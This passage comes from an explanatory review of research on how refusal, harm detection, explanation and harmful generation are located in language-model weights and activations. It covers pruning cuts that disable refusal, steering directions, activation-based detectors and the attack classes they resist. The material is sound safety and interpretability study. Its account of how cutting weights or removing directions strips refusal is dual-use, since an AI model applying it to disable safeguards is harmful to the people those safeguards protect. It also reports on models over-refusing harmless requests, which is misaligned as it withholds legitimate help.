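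Without prefilling, the surviving abilities were hard to see because the cut models refused so often. Llama refused 100 per cent of requests to explain a harm, up from 50 per cent before the cut, and Qwen-14B refused 99 per cent, up from 1 per cent. Qwen-14B also refused 91 per cent of the yes-or-no detection questions, up from none, while Llama refused 18 per cent. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models still have the knowledge but refuse too readily to show it. To get answers, they prefilled the replies with a neutral opening for the detection questions and with the first ten tokens of a suitable reply for the explanations.

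This is an inconvenience for a content moderation team, but perhaps not a serious one, because a team that runs the model itself can supply the opening words every time. However, those ten tokens could help a damaged model by starting it on a good explanation, so the prefilled scores may slightly overstate how well it can explain a harm unaided.

### Where the weights are

Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that are still intact. If so, refusal should depend on a short run of consecutive layers. They tested this by cutting weights only within such a run and checking whether that worked as well as making the same cut throughout the model.

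They first cut each half of the model separately. If cutting one half came within 0.05 of the full cut's StrongREJECT score, they divided that half again, then trimmed single layers from either end while the result held. If neither half was enough, they tried stretches half the model's length, starting at different layers. They decided in advance to count an ability as localised only if cutting a quarter of the layers or fewer reproduced the full effect.

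Just five consecutive layers out of 32 were enough for refusal to pass in Llama, six out of 48 in Qwen-14B and seven out of 64 in Qwen-32B.

Harmful generation didn't pass the test in any model. In Llama, limiting the cut to a stretch of 16 layers worked about as well as the full cut, with a score of 0.32 compared with 0.35. But cutting only the best eight-layer stretch within those 16 left the score at 0.61, close to the intact model's 0.67. In Qwen-14B, cutting the best half-length stretch lowered the score only to 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the full cut. In Qwen-32B, the best half-length stretch left the score at 0.62, compared with 0.46 for the full cut.

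The weights that produce harmful answers are scattered through much of the model. Orgad and colleagues point out that this is evidence against the cut removing a single step in producing a harmful answer, because a single step should have been confined to a few layers. The paper's original title called the mechanism "unified", while the revised title uses the weaker phrase "shared across harm types". The revised title fits the evidence better, because different harms depend on many of the same weights but those weights are not concentrated in one place.

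The comparison with refusal is not quite even, though. For refusal, the researchers used an older method that removes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own. Even a sixth of that cut is several hundred times bigger than the entire cut for harmful generation, so some of the difference may come from the size of the cuts rather than how the two abilities are arranged.

### A different way of choosing the weights

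In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) also reduced unsafe answers by cutting weights, but they chose the weights without gradients and worked mainly on Mistral models. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one scoring formula.

They collected safe and unsafe replies from each model and had a separate language model label them. For each kind of reply, they multiplied the size of every weight by how active its input was while the model wrote, then divided the unsafe figure by the safe one. If a weight of 0.5 has an input activity of 8 during unsafe replies and 2 during safe ones, the figures are 4 and 1, and the ratio is 4. The size of the weight appears in both figures and almost cancels out, so the ratio mostly picks out weights whose inputs are more active during unsafe replies. Unlike the score that Orgad and colleagues used, the ratio doesn't show whether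 a weight supports an unsafe reply or works against it.

Si and colleagues cut 10 per cent of the weights in one component of the model, recalculated the scores, then repeated this with another component until they had removed about 3 per cent of the model. They tried several sequences of cuts in parallel and kept those that most increased the loss on unsafe replies relative to the loss on safe ones.

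| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Utility, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.17% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.00% → 0.67% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
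| A Llama-3 variant (8B) | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

The harmless requests in this test look dangerous at first glance. After the cut, Mistral-7B refused almost half of them, twice as many as before, a spillover much like the one onto financial questions. But a cut that reduces harmful answers doesn't always make a model more cautious. Further training had weakened the Llama-3 variant's safeguards before the experiment, and after the cut it gave fewer unsafe answers and also refused fewer harmless requests.

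Choosing the cuts gradually was important. When Si and colleagues removed 3 per cent of Mistral-7B uniformly in one go, unsafe answers fell only to 11.2 per cent and utility fell sharply to 2.70. In all three Mistral models, their gradual method selected only two kinds of component, the last grid of weights in a layer's attention part and the last grid in its feed-forward part. These grids write each part's result back into the list of numbers passing through the model. In Mistral-7B, the method selected 18 components of the first kind and 9 of the second.

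In both studies, a targeted cut reduced harmful answers across several families of models while leaving most ordinary ability in place. The three per cent cut removed at least 3,000 times the share of weights that Orgad and colleagues removed, and it lowered Mistral-7B's utility by nearly a full point on a ten-point scale. The models and tests were different, but the much smaller cut found with the signed score is a good reason to prefer that score for locating the weights involved.

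Si and colleagues also provide less evidence that the models lost the ability to produce harmful answers. They left refusal working, and the cut raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 55.7 to 93.2 per cent, which could account for most of the fall in unsafe answers. They also tested four attacks designed to get past the model's safeguards, and the success rates fell from 46–54 per cent to 1–22 per cent. But a model can resist an attack by continuing to refuse, so the lower rates don't show whether the model lost the ability to give harmful answers or became less willing to give them.

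Si and colleagues compared the cut model's loss with the intact model's, token by token, to find out whether the cut model still understood harmful requests. In the example they plotted, the two losses were nearly identical on the request itself. The cut model's loss was much higher on the first token of the unsafe reply and on some of its specific details, and lower on a refusal. The higher loss on details hints that the cut affected content as well as the decision to answer. The matching loss on the request shows that the model could still predict the wording of a harmful request, which it could do without judging the request to be harmful. Orgad and colleagues tested that judgement more directly with yes-or-no questions.

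## Cutting detection, refusal and explanation

Detection mostly survived when Orgad and colleagues cut the weights for harmful generation, but that may only be because detection is harder to break. To test this, they also cut the weights for detection, refusal and explanation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, mostly by applying the same scoring method to examples of each ability.

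### Detection in Llama

Orgad and colleagues could not remove harm detection from Llama without breaking the model. As they cut more weights, detection accuracy, trivia accuracy and the coherence of the model's replies fell together, then collapsed at higher levels of cutting. They conclude that harm detection in Llama is deeply entangled with the core circuits that process language. Because a model that can't form sentences fails every test, they excluded this cut from their comparison across abilities.

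This is plausible, since a model has to understand a request before it can judge it. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. The researchers tried cuts of many sizes, but a different scoring formula or set of protected weights might have produced a cleaner one.

The researchers' own results suggest that they did miss something. When they cut the weights for explanation in Llama, the model gave a "yes" or "no" to only 17 per cent of harmful requests and 38 per cent of harmless ones. Yet its trivia accuracy barely moved, from 0.68 to 0.67, and its trivia answers stayed coherent. So a cut can ruin Llama's answers to the detection question without ruining the model. But the researchers did not find a cut that ruins those answers and leaves the other harm-related abilities intact.

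The length of the answer may be part of the problem. A harmful answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and many of the weights that produce it will support its particular content. The answer to a detection question is one word, and its probability depends on weights used to read the question, follow the instruction and produce a "yes" or "no". Most of those weights are probably also used to answer trivia questions. A useful control would be to cut some other yes-or-no judgement in Llama, such as whether a sentence is about sport. If the model collapsed in the same way, the entanglement would have little to do with harm.

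### Detection in Qwen

The same procedure gave a very different result in Qwen.

| Measure | Intact | Detection weights cut |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to harmful requests | 99% | 0% |
| "No" to harmless requests | 100% | 100% |
| Explanation, prefilled (1 to 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Harmful generation, prefilled (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 100% | 81% |
| Refusal to explain a harm | 1% | 66% |
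| Trivia accuracy | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Average on reasoning and language tests | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Orgad and colleagues interpret this as removing detection while leaving the other abilities largely intact. But the model now answers "no" to every request, so it may still recognize harmful requests and have lost only the ability to answer "yes". Several of the other results fit that possibility better.

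The cut model still refused 81 per cent of harmful requests and answered trivia questions almost as well as before, so something in it must still distinguish the two. That is an easy distinction, and a crude sensitivity to alarming words might be enough to make it. The model also refused 66 per cent of requests to explain a harm, up from 1 per cent. That figure varied a lot between runs, but a model that could no longer detect harm should have refused fewer of these requests.

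The explanation score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt states that the request is harmful and the researchers supplied the first ten tokens of a suitable reply. The model therefore didn't have to identify the request as harmful itself. Still, a model that accurately describes the dangers of a request probably still has some knowledge of what makes requests dangerous.

This cut also lowered Qwen's average score on reasoning and language tests from 0.66 to 0.51, by far the largest drop that any of the cuts caused in that model. The average includes BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. A model that had stopped saying "yes" would do badly on BoolQ, and perhaps on RTE, without reasoning any worse. If most of the drop came from these two tests, the cut removed the model's tendency to answer "yes".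 If the drop was spread across all the tests, the cut did more general damage than "largely intact" suggests. In either case, the cut would not have removed harm detection cleanly.

Models can also favour one answer for reasons unrelated to the question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then in yes-or-no form. In English, this change alone raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent. When Braun asked the models whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant the opposite, four of the five still said "no" more often. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". A cut could therefore turn a mild preference for "no" into a fixed answer without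 affecting the model's ability to recognise harm.

So the cut more likely removed Qwen's yes-or-no report and left much of its recognition in place. Orgad and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and their data can't confirm it or rule it out.

### How to tell recognition from report

The cheapest test would use the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" instead of the answer it picks. Define the margin for a request as

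margin = log(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

The model favours "yes" if the margin is above zero and "no" if it is below. Here are some invented averages:

| Model | Margin on harmful requests | Margin on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | +4 | −4 |
| Cut, recognition kept | −2 | −10 |
| Cut, recognition lost | −6 | −6 |

Both cut models answer "no" to everything and get the same detection score of 0.5. But in the model that kept recognition, the cut has only lowered every margin by 6, so harmful requests still generally have higher margins than harmless ones. We can measure this by drawing random pairs of one harmful and one harmless request and counting how often the harmful one has the higher margin. The result is near 1 if the model still separates them and near 0.5 if it doesn't, even if all the margins have shifted. *Benchmarking LLM Competence* cites earlier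 work in which researchers estimated a model's preference for one answer from an input with no content and then corrected for it. The same correction might restore Qwen's detection without changing its weights.

The researchers could also ask the cut model other questions. If it answers "no" when asked whether Paris is in France, it has lost the ability to say "yes" in general. If it can still label requests "harmful" or "safe", it can still judge harm but has lost one way of expressing that judgement. The researchers could also present the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts from the detection test as ordinary requests. Telling these pairs apart is harder than telling harmful requests from trivia, so a model that refused mainly the harmful ones would be doing more than reacting to an unusual topic.

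A more direct approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, to look for the judgement there. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a similar experiment on refusal. An edit removed refusal almost completely in two model families and halved it in a third. New probes trained after the edit identified moral content with an accuracy of 1.0 in all three, the same as before. If new probes did equally well on Qwen after the detection cut, the activations would still contain the information about harm, although the model might no longer be using it.

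It would also help to know which layers contain Qwen's detection weights. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the signal separating harmful from harmless requests was strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies a refusal kept growing into the late layers. If Qwen works similarly, cutting weights in its late layers could remove the answer without changing a judgement made in earlier layers.

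### What happens when refusal goes

Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal with two different cuts. The larger one uses the older method mentioned earlier, from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), a study led by their co-author Boyi Wei. In that study, the weights contributing to safe behaviour made up less than 3 per cent of a model.

| Model | Refusal | Harmful generation | "Yes" to harmful | "Yes" to harmless | Explanation | Trivia |
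|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, intact | 85% | 0.55 | 99% | 2% | 4.6 | 0.68 |
| Llama, smaller cut | 6% | 0.73 | 99% | 39% | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| Llama, larger cut | 11% | 0.78 | 99% | 63% | 3.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen, intact | 100% | 0.17 | 99% | 0% | 5.0 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, smaller cut | 4% | 0.78 | 63% | 0% | 3.7 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, larger cut | 19% | 0.64 | 18% | 12% | 2.4 | 0.64 |

Only the intact models were prefilled on generation, detection and explanation. Some of the apparent loss in explanation may therefore come from not giving the cut models the first ten tokens of the response.

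Both models could still generate harmful content after either cut, as we would expect if refusal had been hiding that ability. Detection got worse. Llama still flagged nearly every harmful request but also flagged many harmless ones, while Qwen began to miss harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues call this miscalibration, which seems fair for the smaller cuts but is too mild for Qwen after the larger cut. Qwen then flagged 18 per cent of harmful requests and 12 per cent of harmless ones, for a detection score of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

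Nearly all of Llama's extra mistakes were false alarms after either refusal cut and after the cut for harmful generation. Qwen moved towards "no" after both refusal cuts and after the detection cut. Perhaps each model defaults to one answer when damage makes the question harder, in which case these scores again reflect both the model's judgement and its default answer. The default can't be fixed, though, because Braun found that the same Llama model, undamaged, leaned towards "no" on legal questions.

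The explanation results are harder to attribute to habit. After the smaller cut, the models tended to carry out the harmful request instead of explaining what was wrong with it. That lowers the explanation score but doesn't show that the models had lost the knowledge, and prefilling the start of an explanation might have recovered it. After the larger cut, Qwen wrote fluent explanations, but they were wrong. It described a request about pirating software as harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous, and a request about building a network for cyberattacks as harmful because the project would be expensive and slow. In other cases it cited spelling mistakes.

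Here the model wrote plenty but gave the wrong reasons, so the cut seems to have damaged its understanding of harm, or at least its ability to apply that understanding. The larger cut also did some general damage, lowering trivia accuracy by 0.05 and making the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. But the drop in trivia accuracy seems too small to account for explanations this bad.

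On these numbers, disabling refusal would hurt a moderation team more than it helped, even if it stopped the model from repeatedly declining to discuss harmful material. Llama would flag between 39 and 63 per cent of harmless requests as harmful, and Qwen would miss between 37 and 82 per cent of harmful ones.

Refusal may not be a single ability either. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes an experiment that seems to show a double dissociation between two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, an aligned model from Google. The model at first refused every harmful request and every request in a set about itself. Switching off one group of internal features cut refusals of harmful requests to 55 per cent and left refusals of requests about the model at 100 per cent. Switching off a different group cut refusals of requests about the model to 35 per cent and left refusals of harmful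 requests at 95 per cent.

But the 35 per cent came from a program that looks for refusal phrases. A second language model read the same replies and found that most of the change was from formal refusals to politer evasions, and that the tested model disclosed little more than before. Orgad and colleagues also measure refusal by its phrases, so some of their lost refusals could be evasions. Evasion can't be the main explanation for the refusal cuts, because harmful-generation scores were high after them. It could be for the fall from 100 to 81 per cent after Qwen's detection cut, since that model gave few useful harmful answers.

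### Removing only the needless refusals

Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they contain an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill the lights. In *ProSafePrune*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these refusals while keeping the justified ones. Probes showed that Llama-2-7B's activations represented such requests as much more harmful than they were, especially in the deeper layers. The researchers edited the weights to weaken this exaggerated signal while trying to preserve the model's representation of harmless requests.

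| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Harmful requests refused, AdvBench | Harmful requests refused, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49% → 85% | 100% → 98.5% | 96% → 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73% → 87% | 99% → 96.5% | 95% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90% → 92% | 99.5% → 99.5% | 92% → 88% |

The edit helped considerably where the problem was severe, and the models kept nearly all of their justified refusals. For example, one Llama model had refused to design a chatbot for moderating harmful content, but answered the request after the edit. Llama-2-7B lost no general ability, and its score on a test of common-sense questions rose from 49 to 53 per cent.

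A variation on this edit gives the most useful evidence on whether refusal is separate from detection. Chen and colleagues removed the model's main harm-related signals, whether or not harmless requests also triggered them. Llama-2-7B then answered even more of the harmless requests, but its refusal rate for harmful ones fell to 79.5 per cent on AdvBench and 71 per cent on JailbreakBench. So justified refusals depend at least partly on an internal representation of harm. During training, that representation also seems to depend on refusal. When the researchers trained the edited model to refuse harmless but alarming requests, its activations again represented those requests as harmful.

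This makes Qwen's detection cut harder to interpret. If refusal depends on recognising harm, a refusal rate of 81 per cent suggests that much of the model's recognition survived. But Llama-2-7B had a similar refusal rate, 79.5 per cent, on the same collection of requests after losing its main harm-related signals. The models and the ways of counting refusals differ, so we shouldn't make much of the similarity. Still, the detection cut may have damaged Qwen's recognition of harm as well as its ability to report it.

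### Refusal against harmful generation

Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between refusal and harmful generation. Cutting the weights for harmful generation made Llama refuse more and give fewer harmful answers, and each of the two refusal cuts had the opposite effects. A single internal mechanism controlling caution could produce this pattern.

The best evidence that refusing and answering are not opposite ends of a single control comes from the harder test described earlier, in which models had both cuts. If they were, a model that stopped refusing should answer, but Qwen2.5-14B neither refused nor answered properly. Its harmfulness score on the HEx-PHI requests was 0.67 with only refusal disabled and 0.13 after both cuts. The evidence is weaker in Llama and weakest in Qwen2.5-32B.

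Cutting detection in Qwen also lowered both scores. Refusals fell from 100 to 81 per cent and prefilled harmfulness from 0.17 to 0.07, while replies stayed as coherent as before. A single control that raises one score as it lowers the other can't easily explain this result either, although the changes are smaller and the drop in refusals may be partly a change in wording.

This pair has the strongest evidence of separation of any pair of the four abilities. It also matters least to a moderation team, which needs detection and explanation to keep working.

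### Explanation

Cutting the explanation weights had a broad effect in Llama and a narrower one in Qwen.

| Measure | Llama, intact → cut | Qwen, intact → cut |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 1.2 | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Coherence of explanations (0 to 1) | 0.82 → 0.24 | 1.00 → 0.71 |
| Harmful generation, prefilled in Qwen | 0.55 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.51 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 85% → 23% | 100% → 98% |
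| "Yes" to harmful requests | 99% → 17% | 99% → 99% |
| "No" to harmless requests | 98% → 26% | 100% → 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.70 |

After the cut, Llama could not reliably explain, answer, refuse or judge harmful requests, and most of what it wrote about them was incoherent. Its performance on trivia barely changed. This suggests that Llama's harm-related abilities share something that trivia does not need. The shared part may not be specific to harm, because the cut model also failed to give a "yes" or "no" to 62 per cent of the harmless requests in the detection test. It may have lost the ability to follow instructions that ask it to analyse a request.

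Qwen kept more, still answering "yes" to 99 per cent of harmful requests and never to a harmless one, although it answered neither "yes" nor "no" to 38 per cent of the harmless ones. Under prefilling, harmful generation rose from 0.17 to 0.51. Orgad and colleagues suspect that some of the explanation weights also contribute to refusal. Since the model still refused 98 per cent of harmful requests without prefilling, the cut seems to have weakened its ability to refuse once a reply had begun.

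But this cut hardly removed explanation from Qwen, whose score of 3.7 is about two thirds of the way up a scale that starts at 1. The smaller refusal cut also lowered explanation to 3.7, the generation cut lowered it to 3.9, and the larger refusal cut lowered it to 2.4. A cut meant to remove explanation should at least lower it more than cuts meant to remove something else. So neither model is a clean case of explanation disappearing while the other abilities stay. We can't say whether that is because explanation depends on all the others or because the researchers' examples of explanations did not identify the weights behind it well.

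### Do different weights mean different mechanisms?

The weight sets for the four abilities barely overlap, with every Jaccard index below 0.033, so Orgad and colleagues conclude that the circuits are largely disjoint. But harmful generation also collapsed in Llama after the explanation cut, which gives some reason to doubt that conclusion.

Two sets with few weights in common can also serve the same ability. Orgad and colleagues report that the two sets that disabled refusal overlap by only 0.02 per cent, but whether this is a counterexample depends on what the percentage is a share of. One set is about 2,600 times as large as the other, so their Jaccard index could not exceed 1/2,600, or about 0.04 per cent, even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. If 0.02 per cent is a Jaccard index, about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger. The two sets are nearly disjoint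 only if the figure is a share of the smaller set.

A stronger counterexample is the control in which the researchers cut the next-ranked weights for harmful generation. These weights did not overlap with the original set, yet cutting them worked almost as well in Llama. If different sets of weights can support the same ability, finding different sets for two abilities doesn't prove that the abilities are separate.

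Set size also affects the comparison between abilities. An index of 0.033 means very little overlap if the sets are similar in size, but it could also mean that one set lies entirely inside another about 30 times as large.

How low 0.033 is depends on how much overlap to expect between sets that serve the same purpose. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) provide a rough comparison. They applied methods meant to find the parts of a model responsible for safe behaviour to ten different collections of examples. For the two methods that score individual weights, the Jaccard index across all ten resulting sets of weights was between 0.28 and 0.72. After they removed the weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.37.

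Sets found for one purpose in one model can therefore differ greatly. Even so, 0.15 is more than four times 0.033, and an overlap across ten sets is harder to achieve than an overlap between two. Although the models and procedures differed, the comparison suggests that the four abilities Orgad and colleagues studied do have different weights at the top of their rankings.

The text used to find the weights may explain part of that difference. Li and colleagues also built text collections that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With methods that score individual weights, collections with more similar content produced more similar sets of weights (correlations between 0.51 and 0.77). The texts for Orgad and colleagues' four abilities differ greatly in length and form, which could explain some of the separation between their weight sets.

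One check would be to find the detection weights twice, once from "yes" and "no" answers and once from short written verdicts on the same requests. If the two sets overlapped much more than the sets for detection and generation do, the low index between abilities would be good evidence that the model handles them differently. If they overlapped just as little, the index would mostly reflect the form of the answers.

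## Reading and steering the model's internal signals

The texts that Orgad and colleagues used to find their weights ranged from one-word answers to long replies, which makes the resulting sets of weights hard to compare. Activations avoid much of this problem because researchers can record them at one position in the prompt, before the model writes anything, and look for both harm detection and refusal in the same list of numbers. They can also check whether a model detects harm even when its answers don't show it.

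### Extracting a direction

Researchers usually find a direction by comparing two sets of prompts. In *HARC*, for example, they ran each model on 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, recorded the activations at the same layer and position each time, and averaged each set. The direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to a length of 1:

direction = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of the difference

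Suppose a layer holds only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6), and two harmless ones produce (1, 1) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives the direction, (0.6, 0.8).

To score a new request, we multiply its two numbers by 0.6 and 0.8 and add the results. The harmful average scores 7.8 and the harmless average 2.8, so a sensible cutoff is the midpoint, 5.3. To steer the model, we add a multiple of the direction to its activations. Adding five times the direction to the harmless average, (2, 2), gives (5, 6), so the next layer receives what it normally would for a typical harmful request.

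This method picks up any difference between the two sets, and harmfulness may not be the only one. An aligned model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the sets also differ in refusal. If the first number in the example rises with harmfulness and the second with refusal, a harmful request that the model is about to answer might be at (5, 2). It scores 4.6, so we would classify it as harmless, although its first number matches the harmful average. A harmless request that the model is about to refuse, at (2, 6), scores 6.0, so we would classify it as harmful. Because the direction mixes harmfulness with refusal, it fails when a request has one without the other.

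In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues extracted a direction this way at the end of the prompt. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues have since found several refusal directions that work independently. Researchers often assumed that the refusal direction represented harmfulness, and Zhao and colleagues tested that assumption.

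### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

A chat program wraps each request in a template that adds a few tokens after the request to mark where it ends and the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt. The full request is available at both positions, so a model could in principle represent the same things at each.

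The researchers located two clusters of activations at each position, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then took requests that the model had handled wrongly when no attack was used and checked which cluster each was closer to.

| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
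| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful | Harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless | Harmful |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by what the model is about to do at the end of the prompt. The researchers also checked the neighbouring positions, and only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all the models they tested. It is plausible that only this position works, since the request is incomplete at earlier tokens and later ones may already reflect the decision to answer or refuse.

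Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. A model might answer a harmful request because it has misclassified the request as harmless. The activations would then still group by harmfulness, but some requests would be in the wrong group.

### Asking about harm while steering

To settle this, Zhao and colleagues designed a prompt in which harmfulness and refusal would push a model towards different words. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This made the correct answer sound like agreement for harmful requests and like refusal for harmless ones. They then steered the model along the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction separately.

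| Request | Without steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as baking a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering along the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while steering along the refusal direction generally doesn't. The results on harmless requests alone can't establish the claim about the refusal direction. For these requests, the model answers "No" with or without steering along that direction, either because its judgement hasn't changed or because the direction promotes words like "No" regardless of the question.

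The results for harmful requests are more informative. Adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If that direction represented harmfulness, the answer should have stayed "Certainly", so the refusal and harmfulness directions are clearly different. However, the result also shows that refusal steering can change a model's answers about harm, so it is not good evidence that the model's underlying judgement of harm stayed the same.

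In an online discussion of the study, one of the researchers similarly described the refusal direction's effect as shallow because it directly elicits refusal tokens. The researcher added that without the instruction to choose between two words, steering towards refusal sometimes makes the model ignore the question and decline, and sometimes makes it give an answer close to "No".

The two signals are also connected, because adding the harmfulness signal makes a model refuse harmless requests even when nobody has asked about harm. The simplest explanation is that models normally refuse because they have detected harm. If so, a model could stop refusing and still detect harm, but losing harm detection should also stop it from refusing. Qwen2.5-14B still refused most harmful requests after Orgad and colleagues cut its detection weights, which supports the view that the cut mainly removed its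 ability to answer "yes".

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A detector built from one category could therefore miss harmful requests in others.

### Detecting harm without asking

A model that refuses to discuss harmful requests can't easily report on them, as happened with Qwen after the cut for harmful generation. Latent Guard, a detector built by Zhao and colleagues, avoids this problem because it doesn't need the model to write anything. It checks whether the activations at the end of a request are closer to the harmful cluster or the harmless one.

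Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion weights that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. The tests used requests that had got past a model's safeguards through several classes of attack, along with ordinary requests that the model had wrongly answered or refused. Latent Guard, using Qwen2's activations, correctly classified 75 per cent of the attacks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3. Zhao and colleagues single out persuasion as a particular strength, and describe Latent Guard's overall performance as comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3's.

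These attacks had already succeeded against Qwen2. If Qwen2 had answered because it failed to recognise the harm, its activations should not have helped detect it. They did help in three quarters of cases, so in those cases refusal failed somewhere after recognition. Qwen2 may have misjudged the requests in the other quarter.

Newer detectors use more of the model's activations. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao et al., 2026) describes one that selects and combines informative neurons from many layers, weighting some layers more than others. The detector substantially outperformed the leading open guard models while training 250 times fewer parameters, and it can check a reply as the model writes it.

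A moderation team may detect harm better by reading a model's activations than by asking it a question. This method works even on a model that refuses everything, but a classifier trained on the activations can learn to react to alarming words instead of harm. The classifier also only flags a request, so a human reviewer would still need the model to explain what is wrong.

### Recognising harm in the middle of a harmful answer

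How separate the harmfulness and refusal directions are depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* found that they are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27, so a cosine from a single layer can make the two concepts look either entangled or separate. Some of the similarity in the middle layers could come from the method, because *HARC* extracted both directions from the same requests, at different positions. If both positions mainly carry information about the request's content at layer 12, the two directions will be similar there whatever happens in later layers.

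They also measured both signals at layer 27 during successful attacks of three general classes.

| Class of attack | Harmfulness, end of request | Refusal, end of prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Role-play fits the pattern that Zhao and colleagues describe, in which the model detects the harm but answers anyway. More surprisingly, the model also answered reworded requests even though the refusal signal was present at the end of the prompt, so that signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. Obfuscation seems to prevent the model from detecting the harm, at least before it starts to answer.

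To get the signals during the reply, the researchers averaged the activations over its first 32 tokens. They compared harmful replies with harmless ones to find the harmfulness direction, and refusals with harmful replies to find the refusal direction. Under role-play and rewording, both signals were about as strong as in other harmful replies. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, even if it missed the harm in the request, but too late to stop the reply. They measured each class of attack at the token where its signal peaked, so the results show that the model recognises harm at some point in the reply, but not that it does so throughout.

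### Training the two signals to fire together

If attacks work by separating harm detection from refusal, then tying the two together should make a model harder to attack. The training method in *HARC* penalises a model when either signal is weak on a harmful request:

penalty = max(0, *m* − harmfulness) + max(0, *m* − refusal)

Here *m* is the strength each signal should reach. If *m* is 0.5 and a role-play attack leaves harmfulness at 0.6 and refusal at 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, and training strengthens only the refusal signal. On harmless requests, the method adds a penalty when either signal is above zero. It applies the same rule during replies, to catch harm the model missed in the request. It also trains the model on written refusals and keeps its answers to harmless requests close to its original answers.

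Since training on refusals could explain any improvement, the researchers trained another copy of each model on the same data without the penalties on the two signals.

| Model | Successful attacks | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Same data, ordinary training | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Same data, signals tied together | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
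| Same data, ordinary training | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Same data, signals tied together | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Tying the signals together cut successful attacks by a factor of 4.7 in both models, with almost no change in general ability. Ordinary training achieved much of that reduction, but it made the models refuse far more harmless requests. With the signals tied together, the models refused fewer harmless requests containing alarming words than before. This is better evidence than the drop in attacks that the harmfulness signal tracks actual harmfulness, because a model that had learned to refuse alarming words would refuse those requests too.

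The method was much less effective against obfuscation, where the attack success rate fell only from 35 to 29 per cent in Llama and from 41.7 to 34 per cent in Qwen. The researchers point out that the method strengthens an existing signal and can't create one, so it helps little when a model doesn't detect the harm. Someone with access to the weights could also undo the training fairly easily.

### The route from recognition to refusal

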